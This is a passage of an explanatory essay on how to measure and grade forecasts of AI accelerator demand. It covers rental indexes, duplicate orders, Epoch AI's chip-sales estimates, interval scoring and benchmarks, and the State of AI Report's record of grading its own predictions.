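Even the rents are uncertain. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly, because they use different data and cover different dates. Other indexes mix several kinds of price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts.

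Recent reports also seem to disagree about whether rents are rising. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. But TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that renting Nvidia's B200 without a long contract cost 28% more in November than in May. Both could be right if rents peaked in the autumn. Rents rose less on longer contracts, by 22% for 12 months and 14% for 24 months, which suggests the market expected the shortage to ease.

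Delivery times give a more direct estimate. A chipmaker that ships 250,000 accelerators a quarter and quotes a nine-month wait has about 750,000 on order. If the wait was six months at the end of the previous quarter, the queue has grown by 250,000, so customers must have ordered 500,000 chips this quarter, twice as many as they received. Some companies publish their order backlog, which makes this calculation unnecessary. But the backlog may include orders for delivery years later and orders that customers can cancel.

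Statisticians call data cut off at a limit "censored", and the economist James Tobin published a method for analysing it in 1958. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 accelerators to rent. It rents out all of them on 84% of days and fewer than 900 on about 2% of days. If daily demand follows a bell curve, 1,000 is one standard deviation below the average and 900 is two. The standard deviation is therefore 100 and average demand is 1,100, but average rentals are only 992.

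This works because demand sometimes falls below the limit, and the method uses the assumed bell curve to estimate the rest. A chipmaker that has sold out every quarter for three years has almost no data on demand below the limit, which the method needs. A grader can still score a probability forecast fairly by using the probability the forecast assigned to demand being at least as high as sales.

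### Ordering the same chips twice

Order backlogs can also exaggerate demand. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need, or order the same goods from several sellers and cancel the extras once one delivers.

Suppose buyers want 100,000 chips a quarter, a chipmaker can ship 80,000, and the buyers order 150,000 to improve their chances of getting enough. After a year the chipmaker has a backlog of 280,000 chips, but only 80,000 of that is real unmet demand. If it expands to 150,000 chips a quarter to match its orders, it will clear the real shortage within two quarters, and then a third of its capacity will be idle.

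Cisco, which makes networking equipment, is the best-known example. During the internet boom its customers faced long waits, and many placed duplicate orders. Cisco stocked up on parts to fill those orders. In the quarter to April 2001 its revenue fell about 30% from the previous quarter, and it took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory. Paul Kaihla reported in *Business 2.0* in 2002 that Cisco's own supply chain had made the problem worse. If three contract manufacturers competed to build the same 10,000 routers, each might try to reserve parts for all of them, and the parts makers would see demand for 30,000 routers' worth.

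It is hard to say how much of the loss duplicate orders caused, because real demand for network equipment collapsed at the same time. Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck modelled the problem in 2005 and proved that a manufacturer unaware of duplicate orders will overestimate demand. They concluded that the downturn alone could not explain Cisco's write-down. Their model supports the idea that duplicates contributed, but it can't show how much.

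Better evidence comes from companies that buy equipment for semiconductor factories. Terwiesch, Ren, Ho and Cohen found in 2005 that buyers gave more inflated forecasts to suppliers with a history of late delivery, and that suppliers gave worse service to buyers whose forecasts had been unreliable. Inflated orders are therefore most likely in a shortage, which is when forecasters most need to know true demand.

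Duplicate grid requests create a similar problem by inflating power forecasts. Xie and colleagues compare them with the waiting lists for new wind, solar and storage projects, where historically less than a quarter of the projects have gone into operation.

Double ordering is probably harder with Nvidia's chips than it was with Cisco's routers, since no rival sells a close copy and some contracts require buyers to pay even if they no longer want the chips. But an AI company can still negotiate with several cloud companies at once, and each may order chips hoping to win its business. Those duplicate orders or late data centre openings could explain some of the unsold servers.

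### Estimating how many chips companies sold

No official count of accelerators exists. Chipmakers sometimes publish figures, but they can stop when results are bad. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, then seems to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* infers from $361 million of inventory write-offs that Intel probably missed the target, but nobody outside the company can calculate an outcome ratio.

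Epoch AI's chip-sales dataset fills much of this gap with estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch starts with reported revenue from computing products and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest between chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by a price for that model. Epoch assumes that a B200 sold as part of a larger system costs $33,000 to $42,000, so $10 billion of B200 revenue could represent 238,000 to 303,000 chips.

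Google's TPUs are harder to estimate because Google uses most of them itself. Epoch AI therefore estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Around 65% of that was for custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for 90% of those, or roughly $12 billion. The price per chip is then:

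Price = cost of making the chip ÷ (1 − Broadcom's profit margin)

The newest TPU in the dataset costs about $5,000 to make, so its price would be $12,500 at a 60% margin and $10,000 at a 50% margin. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 25% more chips. Epoch AI settles on a price of about $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending.

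According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Suppose a forecaster predicted sales of 1 million chips and Epoch AI estimates 1.3 million, with a range of 870,000 to 1.95 million. The outcome ratio could then be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.95, so the forecast may have been slightly too high or only about half the true figure.

With that much uncertainty, we can be confident which way a forecast missed only if the outcome ratio is above 1.5 or below 0.67. The ratio for *AI 2027*'s forecast of the world's chip stock is 1.1, well inside those limits. A total for many companies should be more reliable than a figure for one, because some errors cancel, but a ratio of 1.1 is still weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

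Later revisions to outcome estimates can also change a forecast's score. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed a figure of just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match in March (*Changelog*, 2026). A forecast of 2 million would have been 20% too low against the January estimate and 43% too high against the March one.

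A forecast's score can also depend on its unit. When Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates the same winter, the estimated number of chips rose by 5% but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%, mainly because Epoch now assumed that Google had switched to newer models sooner. A forecast in chips would have scored about the same after the revision, but a forecast in H100-equivalents might have scored differently.

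Checks against companies' own figures are not always independent. Epoch AI found that a bug had made its model use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed its count of Hopper chips above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. The adjustment was sensible, but it makes the match with Nvidia's figure weak evidence that the method works.

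Growth rates are often more reliable than totals. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of TPU computing capacity doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If the assumed prices are 20% too low in both quarters, both totals are too high, but the doubling is still correct.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

A forecast can become impossible to check if the definition of what it counts changes. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* explains that Nvidia first named its Vera Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, and later renamed it NVL72, after its 72 packages. As with the two ways of counting Blackwells, such a change can make a correct forecast look wrong by a factor of two. AMD's dollar estimates of the market have the same problem, because AMD has widened them to include CPUs and networking.

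Many of the most detailed forecasts are also available only to paying clients. In an article on Google's TPUs, SemiAnalysis wrote that it had told subscribers about "massive upward revisions" to 2026 TPU orders months before this became the consensus. That may well be true, but other readers can't see the original note or what else the firm told clients that month.

The details of how forecasts were graded can also be private. The public summary of *Scoring Our 2025 Cloud Predictions*, by the research firm Forrester, says that two predictions were spot-on, one was early and two "did not fully come to pass (yet)", but the full report is behind a login. Forrester's blog post about the exercise, *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions*, describes the grading as strict, which most readers cannot check.

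Forecasters advertise their successes, and journalists look for people who were right. If 100 analysts each have a 10% chance of getting within 5% of the outcome by luck, about ten will do so in any year, and one will probably do so two years running. That analyst will look like an expert to anyone who hasn't seen the other 99 analysts' forecasts.

Conditional forecasts bring a different difficulty, because the condition may never be met. Nobody can score the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation of what 3 million H200s would do for China's computing power, because Beijing let in far fewer. If a forecaster also gives a probability that the condition will occur, a grader can at least score that.

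### Feedback and shared mistakes

Forecasts can change the investment they describe. If an analyst correctly warns that memory supply will fall 20% short of demand in 2029, and memory makers prevent the shortage by building another factory, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. The reverse may have happened before the 2026 shortage. Long-range forecasts in 2024 predicted that memory revenue would level off. If memory makers delayed building because they believed this, the forecasts helped cause the price rise that made them wrong.

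Feedback can also make a bad forecast look good, as could happen if lenders react to SemiAnalysis's cuts. A grader would need to know what would have happened without the forecast, so its accuracy often can't be fully separated from its influence.

Forecasters also tend to be wrong together. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, those forecasts contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

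Independent forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of different forecasts had a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would provide hardly any more. WSTS and TechInsights, for example, both badly underestimated memory prices in their forecasts for 2026. Someone studying whether forecasters are too cautious should count these as closer to one miss than two.

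### Errors in dollars and in ratios

Once an outcome is known, a grader has to decide how to measure the error, and that choice can change which forecast looks better. Suppose one analyst predicts $500 billion for a market that reaches $1 trillion, and another predicts $20 billion for a market that reaches $60 billion. The first analyst did worse in dollars, with an error of $500 billion against $40 billion, but the second did worse by ratio, because the outcome was three times the forecast rather than twice.

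Measuring errors in dollars is better for a company deciding how much money it could lose. Ratios of actual to forecast demand are usually better for judging skill in a fast-growing market, because with dollar errors the last and largest year determines almost all of the score. Graders should average the logarithms of the ratios, not the ratios themselves. A forecaster with ratios of 2 and 0.5 was too low once and too high once by the same factor, but the plain average of 1.25 wrongly makes the forecasts look consistently low.

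Ordinary percentage errors have a similar flaw. The error is measured as a percentage of the outcome, so a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. A forecaster scored this way has a reason to guess low.

### Scoring a range

If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them. The share that does is called coverage, and measuring it takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% ranges will see six or fewer outcomes inside them about 12% of the time. Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could score 80% by giving eight ranges from zero to infinity and two so narrow that they are almost certain to miss. The older electricity scenarios had no stated coverage, so whether an outcome fell inside them is weak evidence of their quality.

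The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery described in 2007, penalises both wide ranges and misses:

Score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the range, and α is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and each unit of distance adds ten points to the score. A lower score is better.

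Suppose two analysts give 80% ranges for chip spending, in billions of dollars, and the outcome is 1,800:

| Range | Width | Distance missed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1,100 | 200 | 700 | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| 600–2,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |

The wide range scores much better here. If the outcome had been 1,000, the narrow range would have scored better, with 200 against 1,400. If the actual outcome and 1,000 were the only two possibilities, the narrow range would score better on average only if 1,000 had more than an 83% chance.

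Because of the multiplier, forecasters score best on average by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the top of an 80% range by $1 billion always adds one point for width, and it saves ten points if the outcome is higher still. This is worthwhile if the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%, so the best upper limit is the forecaster's 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower limit is the 10th percentile. A grader can calculate the whole score with logarithms to stop large markets from dominating the results.

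### Choosing a benchmark

A score means little without something to compare it with. One common measure is:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ benchmark's average error)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the benchmark has a skill of 0.

How skilful analysts' consensus estimates of hyperscalers' spending appear depends heavily on the benchmark. For 2024 to 2026, counting the provisional figure for 2026 and measuring errors with logarithms, analysts' average error was about 50% larger than that of the rule "last year's growth repeats", giving them a skill score of about −0.5. Against the rule "spending stays the same", their score was about 0.4. Graders should therefore choose the benchmark before the outcome is known. The three years were also a boom, which favours a rule that extends growth. That rule would do much worse in the first year of a slump.

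### What to publish in advance

Anyone could score this illustrative forecast: "There is an 80% chance that Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2029, as first reported in its annual results, will be between $400 billion and $900 billion. The median is $620 billion. If Nvidia changes what the category includes and does not publish a figure on the old basis, this forecast is void."

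That statement specifies the quantity, the period, a range with a probability and the source of the outcome. "As first reported" prevents arguments about later revisions. The last sentence covers a change of definition, and a conditional forecast would need a similar sentence for its condition. The forecaster should also name a benchmark and keep the original edition public after updating it.

Firms that sell forecasts could do this without giving them away. On the day it sends a forecast to clients, a firm can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if any word is altered. When the firm later releases the text, readers can check it against the hash. The firm would have to release all its forecasts, though, because publishing only the successful ones would bring back the selection problem.

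### A public record of self-grading

The annual State of AI Report (2026), a review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. The next edition grades each one as a hit, partial hit or miss and briefly explains why. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

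These forecasters are far more open than most, and they acknowledge that they grade themselves and that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits. Partial hits have become more common, making up five of the latest ten predictions, compared with eight of the previous 59.

Some of the full hits also look generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every verdict, counts as a hit the prediction that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the record holder's 2.44 billion parameters. The model cited as proof missed both conditions, scoring 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the record holder's.

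Hardware predictions scored 44%, below average, in a July 2026 analysis, with three hits, one partial hit and four misses. One of the hits was a prediction that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for inference. The evidence was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising money and that hyperscalers were designing their own chips. According to a note, the 2024 edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". A stricter grader might call this prediction a miss, which would lower the hardware score to 31%.

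The other two hardware hits were predictions that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm and that rivals would not seriously reduce Nvidia's market share. None of the eight was about how much hardware anyone would buy, so the record is almost no help in judging forecasts of demand.

The predictions also have no probabilities. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for events that each had a 20% chance, about right for a forecaster who was 50% sure each time, and terrible for one who was 90% sure. The report argues that most of its predictions were unlikely events, but it can't prove this without probabilities recorded at the time.

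Numerical forecasts leave less to the grader's judgement, because anyone can calculate the error without asking the forecasters for a verdict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in AI Digest's survey for 2025 was 88% for the best score on a coding test, and the actual figure was 81%. For yes-or-no predictions, other people's probabilities can serve as a benchmark. The State of AI Report invites readers to vote on its nine predictions for 2027, and if it publishes those votes next year, readers can see whether its authors did better than the voters.
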